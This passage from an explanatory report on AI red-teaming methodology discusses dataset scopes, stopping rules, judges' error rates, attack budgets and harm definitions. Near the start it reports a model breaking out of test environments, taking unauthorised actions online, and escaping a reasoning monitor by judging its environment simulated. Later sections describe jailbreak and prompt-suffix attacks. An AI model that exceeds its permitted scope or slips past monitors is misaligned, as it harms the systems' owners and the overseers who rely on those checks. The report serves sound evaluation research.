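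Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for stating the boundary and enforcing it. Every prompt should specify the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved, since a model with an impossible task often looks for a way around it. A monitor given the scope watches each run and ends it if the model exceeds that scope.

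Monitors can fail too. One type that Anthropic tested, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. These findings come from Anthropic, whose models caused the damage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

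Such a test can also go wrong without a misconfiguration. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Most red-teaming datasets contain nothing comparable to a capture-the-flag exercise, but the prompt that asks an agent to accuse Dave of theft could damage a real person's reputation if the agent had a working email account. The scope of a dataset for agents should require simulated tools or fictitious recipients, and whoever runs it should verify that no message can leave the test environment. The dataset's makers can't enforce this rule on other people's computers.

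### Five ways to finish a collection

Writers could keep adding prompts indefinitely, so someone has to decide when a dataset is finished. The examples in this table are for the invented chatbot dataset.

| Basis for stopping | Example | What a reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Stop on 30 June | How long the team searched | Whether another month would have found more |
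| Goal reached | Stop after one harmful answer in every category | The tested model can fail in every category | How often it fails |
| Quota | Stop at 1,000 prompts | The size of the dataset | How many prompts are rewordings of others |
| Coverage | Stop at 50 prompts in each of 20 categories | No listed category is empty | Which harms the list leaves out |
| Saturation | Stop when 200 new prompts in a row reveal no new type of failure | This team has stopped finding new types | Whether a different team would find some |

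An end date is the easiest exit criterion to plan and budget for. PTES recommends adding 20% to the estimated time for interruptions, and if there are none, the testers can use the extra days to retry a weakness they had failed to exploit. Two teams with the same deadline may therefore have spent different amounts of time searching, so the hours worked are more informative than the date.

Stopping when a goal is reached can distort the success rate. If a team collects prompts until 20% of them succeed against its test model, the 20% comes from the stopping rule. This is fine if the team only wants to show that a weakness exists, but the 20% is not a valid measurement of the model.

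Quotas encourage padding. A writer who is 30 prompts short will probably reword old ones, and a language model asked for 500 examples may do the same, as AdvBench's questions about bombs suggest. Setting a minimum number of prompts for each category spreads them more evenly, but doesn't prevent rewording within a category.

Saturation comes closest to the intuitive idea of having searched enough. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped recruiting after 22 interviews, when they judged that they had reached it. Few of the participants worked in industry, so ten more interviews at AI companies might well have produced something new. A dataset team has the same problem, since five computer science students may run out of ideas long before a nurse or a debt collector would. The result also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. The search will reach saturation much sooner if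 "bad medical advice" is one type than if wrong doses and missed emergencies are separate types.

A sensible scope might combine a minimum number of prompts per category, a saturation rule that people from different backgrounds have to meet separately, and a final date in case they never do. It also needs conditions for stopping early, as the hospital's agreement had. The team might pause if a provider withdraws its permission, if a tester becomes distressed, or if an agent reaches a real system. The scope should name the person who can allow testing to resume.

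### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose a team runs 300 prompts and the judge finds no harmful answers. The model's true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression as for an attacker who fails *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

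(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 300, the bound is about 1%. A failure rate of 2% is unlikely, because it would produce 300 clean answers in only about one in 430 such tests. A rate of 0.5% is compatible with the result and would mean 5,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 clean answers.

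The bound holds only if the prompts are a random sample from the population the scope describes. If that population is everything customers asked a particular chatbot in March, the team can draw 300 messages at random. Few red-teaming datasets work this way, because their writers deliberately choose difficult prompts. Three hundred prompts written by three friends may all miss the same kinds of attack, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 300. Running one prompt 300 times gives a valid bound, but only for that prompt on that system.

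The judge matters here too. If it overlooks half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles, from 1% to 2%.

Anthropic's incidents show that a clean result may reveal little about rare failures. Its first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had a 98.7% chance of missing all six. The 1% bound from such a clean sample would have been correct but of no use to the companies concerned. Four of the six runs also came from the same exercise, so the choice of exercises mattered more than the number of runs.

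### What "complete" can mean

One practitioner remarked that nobody could ever try every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense, but prompts can also be longer, use other languages, or refer to events that haven't happened yet.

The number of possible prompts has no upper limit, so no dataset can cover a meaningful percentage of them. Weighting prompts by how likely people are to type them doesn't solve this, because the weights would depend on the users and would change when a new attack became popular. A dataset can therefore be complete only relative to a list that someone has drawn up. If the scope requires 50 prompts for each combination of 20 categories of harm, three kinds of user and two languages, the team can finish when all 120 combinations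 have their 50 prompts. If someone later adds a 21st category, the dataset becomes incomplete again.

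## Whether a written definition of harm can replace individual judgement

The fourth premise in the argument for a written scope is that writing its elements down before collection reduces reliance on individual judgement. This is easy to accept for most elements; for example, anyone can check whether a limit of ten attempts per request was followed. Harm is more difficult, because two people can read the same definition and the same answer and still disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

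Penetration testers can usually tell whether an attack has worked by checking the owner's rules about who may open which record. The CVSS survey showed that security experts disagree about how severe a weakness is, but they disagree much less about whether it let someone in. Nobody has a comparable list of what a chatbot may write for each user. Whether a paragraph about knives is harmful depends on the law, the culture, the reader and what the reader does next.

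There is good evidence that people agree more often when they share a written definition of harm. Their agreement doesn't mean that their labels are correct, and some judgement is still needed.

### Lyrics, cannabis and a bomb that wouldn't work

Some of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described answers they found hard to classify. A one-line rule for each case, invented for this report, would help with part of the problem.

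Two practitioners, one of whom deleted HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts, were unsure whether a model violates copyright when it supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. A written rule might define an answer as harmful if it reproduces more than 30 consecutive words of a song in copyright. A program could then do most of the judging, flagging a long verse but not a summary of the song. But the rule doesn't settle whether the copying is illegal, because the company may have a licence from the publisher, and a judge who sees only the answer can't know that. The rule also allows a complete chorus of 25 words. A lower limit would catch the chorus, but also more of the short quotations that a music critic needs.

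A third practitioner, who worked abroad, struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. The scope could define an answer as harmful if it helps users break the law of the place where they are. The judge's nationality would then no longer matter. However, the judge rarely knows where the user is, and growing a cannabis plant at home can be legal in Canada but is a serious crime in Singapore. The scope could instead specify Canadian law on a certain date. Judges who know that law would then mostly agree, but the result would be of little use to a company in Singapore. The judges would also have to decide whether telling someone who is about to smoke illegally not to drive afterwards "helps" them break the law.

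The last case is a dangerous request with a useless answer, such as inaccurate or fictional instructions for a bomb. A rule might count instructions for a weapon as harmful only if an expert believes they would work. This excludes the fictional bomb, but two experts may disagree about instructions with one mistake that a competent reader could correct. The rule also doesn't record that the model failed to refuse, which matters because a better-informed model that was equally willing to help would be dangerous.

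*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the AI data company Scale AI, recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer. In the bomb example, the request would score high and the useless instructions would score low. An attack success rate still needs a single yes or no for each test case, so someone has to decide which combinations of scores count as successes.

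These rules replace hard questions with easier ones. Judges count words instead of deciding whether copying is lawful, and look up Canadian law instead of finding out where a user lives. Their judgements will be more consistent, but they will be judging something slightly different from harm.

### Short and detailed definitions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own opinions, so disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, annotators are meant to apply a single view set out in written guidelines, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. A written scope that defines harms is prescriptive.

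To compare the two, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
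| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The percentages look much better than the kappas because annotators who mostly choose the same label will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For the first group, chance agreement, inferred from the published figures, is about 67.4%, so kappa is (0.739 − 0.674) ÷ (1 − 0.674), or about 0.20. This group achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over chance, while the annotators with detailed guidelines achieved nearly four-fifths.

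The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. People who received it agreed no more often than people who went by their feelings. This result counts against any scope that consists of a list of one-line definitions, and against the three rules about lyrics, cannabis and bombs.

The detailed guidelines would probably have less effect on an ordinary sample, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, which left plenty of disagreement to remove. The posts were also no longer than 140 characters, while a chatbot's answer may fill a page. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that some answers begin with a refusal and then give the user what they asked for. The closest evidence for chatbot answers is that BeaverTails' annotators came to agree more with the research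 team over time. They had a detailed guide, but there was no control group without one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write and use. The people writing them need to know both the subject and the data, and annotators need training and time to look things up. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even long guidelines have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgement.

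### Why agreement isn't enough

Suppose a scope defines a harmful answer as one that contains the word "bomb". The judges would agree on every answer, giving a kappa of 1. But they would label a history of the Second World War as harmful and a recipe for poison gas as harmless. The labels would be reliable but not valid, because they wouldn't capture the harm the dataset is supposed to measure.

Errors in real definitions are harder to see. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Twenty such annotators applying a rule against "aggressive language" might agree closely and still mislabel harmless jokes. Röttger and colleagues also cite a study in which instructions that drew annotators' attention to the problem reduced the bias but didn't reliably eliminate it.

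A bad guideline can do more damage than no guideline. When annotators rely on their own judgement, a majority vote cancels out some of their mistakes. But everyone who correctly follows a wrong guideline makes the same mistake, and the high agreement makes the labels look trustworthy.

The choice of evaluators therefore matters as well as what they read. Eight of the 22 practitioners in the interview study used people for at least part of their evaluation, but most had no particular criterion for choosing them. One described his evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Such evaluators might easily agree on what would upset a 14-year-old without having checked with anyone that age.

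Disagreement can also be informative. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in eight countries, which found that opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely but that people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. A team could run a similar small survey before writing the definitions in its scope. If nearly everyone agrees on a type of content, one rule for all users is easy to defend. If opinions differ, the team has to choose whose to follow, and should state that choice in the scope. Thorough surveys are expensive, however. One of the largest in this field collected labels from 641 people, but on only 15 examples.

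*STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models, takes a middle course. It matches annotators to the material by expertise or demographic group and adds an arbitration step that takes their reasoning into account. That reasoning can show whether an annotator misread the answer or holds a different view of harm, a distinction that kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, doesn't capture.

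### Spoilers, allergens and invented landmarks

NIST tested written rules in ARIA 0.1, the pilot of its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues covers seven applications from five organisations. In the three scenarios, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals that respected the user's allergies and preferences, or give accurate travel advice. These were harmless substitutes for serious risks. Spoilers, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

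According to the essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, 51 red teamers took part in the exercise between December 2024 and January 2025. They received its goals, definitions and examples of the prohibited information, scenarios in random order, and a questionnaire to complete after each task. NIST's published instructions (2025) are short and concrete. For example, a red teamer could try to break the travel application by making it invent a landmark or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

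Each scenario had a "guardrail" that specified what the application could share and what it had to withhold. An application violated its guardrail if it released prohibited content or held back permitted content. A television chatbot could fail by revealing who dies or by refusing to name an actor's other shows. Dataset makers could copy this rule to prevent a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything.

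Annotators then judged the conversations against written criteria. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, the annotators were trained and calibrated and gave feedback on the process, and a second level of review checked the quality of their work. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, which came from scripted tests and ordinary use as well as attacks. In 741 annotations, they judged whether the guardrail had been violated, answering "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%).

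That is a lot for such simple rules on subjects that cause little moral disagreement. One reason may be that annotators need facts as well as rules. An annotator can understand the spoiler rule and still not know whether a character really dies in season five. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* also encouraged participants to try situations that the written criteria didn't cover, such as ambiguous requests and culturally specific references. Real adversaries would do the same, but annotators have no rule for the conversations this produces.

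NIST also published calibrated results, with 49 violations, 218 non-violations and no undecided cases. Calibration may have resolved the doubts, but this set is much smaller, so it may not include the hardest conversations.

Annotators' and users' answers produced different risk scores for one of the television applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. When people used the application normally, the annotators' answers about guardrail violations produced a score of 3.26, while the users' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a score of 0. Both scores could be accurate, because the annotators also counted withheld information and a user who hasn't seen the series may not recognise a spoiler. Alternatively, the annotators may have counted plot details that no viewer would mind. More agreement among the annotators wouldn't show which explanation is right.

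In a questionnaire, NIST asked red teamers how often it was obvious that a violation had occurred, and whether they had seen harmful output that fell outside the scenario. Dataset makers could also ask their prompt writers the second question to find harms that their definitions missed.

### A model card as the standard

At the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024, participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against its own documentation. This was a model card, which describes what a model is for and how it should behave. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports of flaws, defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The judges, who included several of the paper's authors, considered whether each flaw was important, well supported by evidence, and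 inconsistent with the documentation. They paid out $7,400 in prizes.

The judges had to decide what was harmful, even though in principle they only had to compare the model's behaviour with the card. This was because the vast majority of reports concerned the card's claims about WildGuard, a filter that was supposed to block harmful uses. Sometimes the decision depended on the user's state of mind, since it could be wrong to refuse someone with a harmless purpose. It also depended on culture and law. For example, certain depictions of religious figures are taboo in some places and celebrated in others. CSET (2024) concluded from the event that deciding what counts as a harm is often "still deeply subjective". The judges evaluated every report by hand, which took the whole weekend.

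They also changed the criteria during the event. At first they rejected most reports, often because a participant had found a single prompt that worked rather than a systematic failure. To keep people motivated, they began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a wider pattern. Participants then submitted many single jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. A security engineer who relied on jailbreaks found this frustrating, but later demonstrated more systematic failures and won $2,350 in total.

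Participants could also negotiate with the judges. In *GRT2 Review* (Farley), a participant recalls supplying more data over several rounds until "the judges and I aligned". He concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts. The organisers had planned the event in three months and deliberately gave little direction beforehand. Better preparation might have avoided some of the confusion, but the judges still wouldn't have known what a user was thinking.

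The judges sometimes needed specialist knowledge, for instance to tell whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. They could consult legal experts at the event. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Reports from the general public would be more varied and require more kinds of expert.

### Judgement that others can contest

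A written definition largely just moves judgement from the people who apply it to the people who write it. The guidelines in the hate speech experiment recorded someone's decision about what should count as hateful, and 20 people followed that decision. But Röttger and colleagues point out that once a view is in writing, other people can review, challenge and disagree with it.

According to OLMo's model card at DEF CON, the model supported all common uses. A policy researcher taking part realised that this could include legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it incorrect or invented. The judges then updated the card to exclude this use. If they had not written their standard down, they could have replied that nobody had ever meant to include legal advice. Another document did exclude it, but the participants hadn't been shown that document.

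The challenge succeeded because the people responsible for the card were present and could edit it. Users of a published dataset can complain to its makers or delete the prompts they disagree with, but the original definitions may stay as they are. The new card also didn't make OLMo better at law. McGregor and colleagues expect it to make harm from bad legal advice much less likely among responsible users, but this depends on those users reading the card.

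McGregor and colleagues distinguish between listing forbidden uses, which allows everything else, and listing permitted uses, which excludes everything else. A harm taxonomy resembles a list of forbidden uses, so a judge who follows it strictly will pass any harm it omits. An "Other" category would let judges report such harms, but they would have to use their own judgement to recognise them.

People can contest a definition only if it is specific enough. HarmBench has a written standard, what "most reasonable people" would want, but readers can't tell from it whether song lyrics are harmful. NIST's risk categories for generative AI seem to have a similar problem. In October 2024, about 40 researchers used them in a two-day red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they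 found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but that some of the categories were too vague to be useful. NIST never published the results, and the article relies partly on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know which categories failed or why. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper about a public red-teaming exercise, repeats the criticism that popular lists of harms are too general for most tests. ARIA 0.1 avoided this problem by giving each scenario its own rules.

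A team that sees the results before defining harm can adjust the definition until its preferred model wins, perhaps without fully realising it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* therefore recommends fixing the scoring rule before anyone knows the results. The rule should cover how judges are trained, what happens when they disagree, and whether they can see information that could bias them, such as which model wrote an answer.

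The fourth premise is therefore true only in a limited form. Detailed guidelines make a label depend less on who judges the answer and more on who wrote the guidelines. Judges still have to interpret unclear cases, and the guideline writers have more influence than any single judge had before.

### Who should write the definition

A model's developer knows what it is for and has to deal with the consequences if it causes harm. But a developer that publishes its own scores has a reason to choose a definition of harm under which its model does well. At DEF CON, staff of the Allen Institute for AI helped judge complaints about the institute's own model. They seem to have been generous, since the model card contained deliberately unachievable claims and the judges paid people for disproving them. A company with a product to sell might be less generous. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* also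 mentions the criticism that in-house red teams favour developers' categories of harm over ones users might propose.

A public body has a better claim to speak for everyone, but its definitions can change with the government. Many organisations use NIST's framework for managing AI risks, although NIST isn't a regulator. In July 2025, the Trump administration called for removing terms such as "misinformation" from the framework in its AI action plan, The Decoder reports. If the terms were removed, dataset makers who relied on the framework would have to decide whether to keep their prompts about false medical claims, even though those claims would be just as dangerous to patients as before.

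Domain experts can settle many factual questions. A chemist can tell whether a recipe would work, and a lawyer can tell whether legal advice is wrong. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports in a particular field should consider prohibiting that use of its model. The equivalent for a dataset would be to leave out any category that nobody on the team is qualified to judge. Expertise helps less in deciding what people should be allowed to know. A chemist has no special authority on whether a student should be able to get a correct answer about explosives.

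People likely to suffer a harm may notice things that everyone else overlooks. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment directed at them, and warn that definitions may leave out minority views if marginalised people do not help write them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues likewise recommend working with specific groups of users instead of relying on generic taxonomies. However, members of a group often disagree, and someone has to choose which of them to ask.

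*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls for descriptions of concepts such as abusive content to be technical, neutral, unambiguous and collectively informed. These aims can conflict, because a definition negotiated by 30 people is likely to contain compromises, which are often ambiguous. It is also unclear what neutrality would mean for harassment, since journalists and the people who write to them may have very different ideas of what is acceptable.

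For most datasets, it would be sensible for the makers to draft the definitions of harm, for experts to check the factual parts, and for people from the groups most at risk to comment before collection begins. The makers would then publish the final definitions with the objections they rejected. None of these people has the authority to decide what counts as harm, whereas the hospital could decide who was allowed to open a record in its portal. But a reader who shares one of the rejected objections would know which part of the score to distrust.

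## When results from two datasets can be compared

The fifth premise in the argument for a written scope is that it makes results from different datasets comparable. Suppose two teams with published scopes test the same chatbot in the same week. One team reports harmful answers to about 6% of its prompts, and the other reports 16%. A reader wants to know whether one dataset is harder, one judge is stricter, or the two percentages measure unrelated things.

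*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, sets out when it makes sense to compare results from two datasets. It borrows its method from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the trial's patients, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival in a wider population. To call the new treatment "superior", they must also assume that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other,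 however many patients took part.

An ASR is also an estimate, and someone should define what it estimates before collecting any data. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with three elements. The success criteria determine, for any request and answer, whether the answer is harmful. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the prompts represent. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. If the attacker gets one attempt per request, the quantity to estimate is

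*α* = the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a request drawn at random from that population, under those conditions.

A written scope would already cover most of this in its harm definitions, threat model and permitted attacks. A list of categories doesn't fully specify the goal distribution, which also includes how common each kind of request is.

A real test uses a judge to approximate the success criteria and a dataset to approximate the population. Two ASRs can be compared if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying quantities would make sense even if the testers knew them exactly. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own quantity accurately. Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, because they only show how much a result might vary by chance. A biased test with a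 million prompts has a very narrow interval around an inaccurate ASR.

Results need to be comparable when someone uses them to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger, but not when a red team only wants an example of a failure.

### The mix of categories

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests about fraud and 20% of requests for medical advice. One team's dataset has 80% fraud prompts and 20% medical prompts, and another team's has the reverse:

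0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

These are the two percentages from the beginning, and neither team has made a mistake. The mix of requests can also change which model looks safer. A second model that fails on 8% of both kinds of request would look worse than the first on the fraud-heavy dataset and much better on the medical one. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models with 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking shifted with the benchmark and with the weight given to each measure.

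A written scope with a quota for each category would let readers see this problem, but would prevent it only if both teams chose the same quotas. If the teams also publish an attack success rate (ASR) for each category, readers can correct for the different mixes of prompts. With equal numbers of fraud and medical prompts, for example, the first model's ASR would be 11% on either dataset.

This correction is valid only if both teams' medical prompts are equally difficult. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, dataset makers have no principled way to match difficulty across categories and often don't try, so one category may be much harder than another. They cite a study by Chu and colleagues, who reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with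 OpenAI's policy at the time. They concluded that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. One of the two harmless prompts was a question about whether the model could help produce social media posts for a campaign. A written definition of harm could have prevented this if someone had checked every prompt against it.

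Rates of harmful answers for different categories are easier to interpret if the prompts come from harmful requests that people sent to a deployed system. A higher rate for medical advice then means that users with such requests get harmful answers more often. It still doesn't show that the model is inherently weaker on medicine, since those users may ask more persuasively.

### The judge's mistakes

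Now suppose that 5% of a model's answers are truly harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are harmful and the judge catches 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless answers. The observed ASR is therefore 140 out of 1,000, or 14%, and about two-thirds of the apparent successes are false alarms. In general,

expected ASR = share of harmful answers caught × *α* + share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − *α*).

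When harmful answers are rare, false alarms make up most of the observed ASR and hide real progress. If the developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the observed ASR would fall only from 14% to 12%.

A written scope leaves this error untouched. Naming the judge in the scope tells readers which judge made the mistakes, but not how many it made. A scope could, however, require people to check a sample of the judge's decisions and publish both error rates. Readers could then recover the true rate:

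*α* = (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%.

Two teams that use the same judge can still get misleading results, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the expected attack success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% of the second system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones. Testers would therefore have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, which they rarely do.

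The choice of judge has also reversed published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge rated an attack successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge rated the same attack successful on 64% and 36%, respectively.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, isolated the judge's effect on results by having different judges score the same answers. They sent AdvBench's 520 requests to two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using an attack that adds machine-generated text to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found harm in 4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight automated judges, taken from published red-teaming papers or modelled on them, gave rates between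 1.9% and 7.7%.

Six of the eight judges also rated the two models about equally vulnerable, but the other two disagreed on which was more vulnerable. HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool, which was given only the answers, flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals, most of them refusals to help with bombs or other weapons.

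Even with a single judge, the ASR depends on the threshold for success. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its ASR was 4.6% if a score of 3 counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did. The human labels come from one person with one definition of harm, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. But the judges' disagreements don't depend on those labels, and a paper that used only one of the two dissenting judges could have named either model as the safer one, depending on which judge it used.

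### The attack budget

Allowing more attempts per request raises the attack success rate (ASR), because only one attempt has to succeed. If each dataset's written scope states how many attempts are allowed, readers can see whether the limits differ. The two teams can prevent a difference by setting the same limit, provided everyone who runs the datasets keeps to it.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack got far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had compared their own attack, which varies a model's sampling settings, with an established one that adds optimised text to the prompt. On one version of Llama 2, their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the established one on 31%. But their attack generated 392 answers per request and counted as successful if the best of these was harmful, whereas the established attack got a single answer. A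 request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two success rates measure different things. A fairer test would have given the established attack 392 attempts as well.

To test whether the sampling settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers for each request and setting. The ASR for single answers stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. When at least one harmful answer in 49 counted as a success, the ASR rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had practically never worked a small chance on each attempt, which becomes considerable over 49 attempts.

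Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods. On another version of Llama 2, the best method had succeeded on 88% of requests, and many of the others on fewer than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked each of the original questions 50 times, with the model's output set to be very random, and 83% of the questions produced at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the sophisticated attacks may have worked no better than repeating the question. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it many attempts should show that it beats repetition.

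Readers often can't tell when two papers calculate the attack success rate (ASR) differently, because papers define it ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A written scope would help most with this problem. Correcting a comparison afterwards would be much harder, since that requires a record of every attempt.

### Models, attack methods and datasets

An ASR can serve three kinds of comparison, and these differ in how much the testers can hold constant.

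| Comparison | What should stay the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on one dataset | Prompts, settings, number of attempts, judge | The judge errs more on one model's answers, or one model has trained on the prompts |
| Two attack methods on one model | Requests, model, number of attempts, judge | One method produces strange answers that confuse the judge |
| Two datasets on one model | Population of requests, definition of harm, number of attempts, judge | Prompts with the same category name differ in difficulty |

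Models are the easiest thing to compare because one team can run the same test on each. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions.

Comparisons of attack methods can be reliable even with a poor judge if the gap is large. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the model itself. All eight judges rated it far more successful than the attack that adds text to the prompt, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, so only the ranking was reliable. Comparisons with smaller gaps are less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks containing nonsense text may make a model ramble, and that judges may mistake the rambling for compliance.

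Comparing datasets is harder, because everything except the model may differ at once. A dataset's value for comparing models depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, which a single ASR doesn't show. Many practitioners look for prompts that make models fail, and treat the dataset with the higher ASR as the better one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why this is a mistake. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, a failed attack provides no information about which kind of model it is. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models but only 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but the calculation is elementary probability.

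### HarmBench and the length of an answer

Researchers have tried to solve these problems by standardising the test. Before Mazeika and colleagues began HarmBench in 2024, papers on automated red teaming had used at least nine different set-ups. The team found that one overlooked setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases. They called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless". They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences under the same conditions.

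The team also tested possible judges on awkward cases, such as answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many judges from earlier papers failed.

Chouldechova and colleagues interpret the effect of length differently. The ASR fell as answers got longer, but adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. The judge therefore probably caused the drop, perhaps because it was more likely to find a refusal phrase somewhere in a long answer. Fixing the length makes everyone's errors more alike but doesn't remove them. In their view, standardising the set-up isn't enough, because a judge can still make more mistakes on some models than on others.

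A standard also has to be used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running five benchmarks on 24 models themselves.

### AILuminate

MLCommons' AILuminate, the most developed standard today, has something close to a written scope. Its assessment standard describes the imagined users and defines acceptable and unacceptable answers for 12 hazard categories. For defamation, an unacceptable answer is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. False claims about fictional characters, or about people who died at least 25 years ago, are acceptable. Under its guidance for borderline cases, annotators should set aside their personal views, assume good intentions when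 an answer is ambiguous, and allow characters in a story to say things that the chatbot shouldn't.

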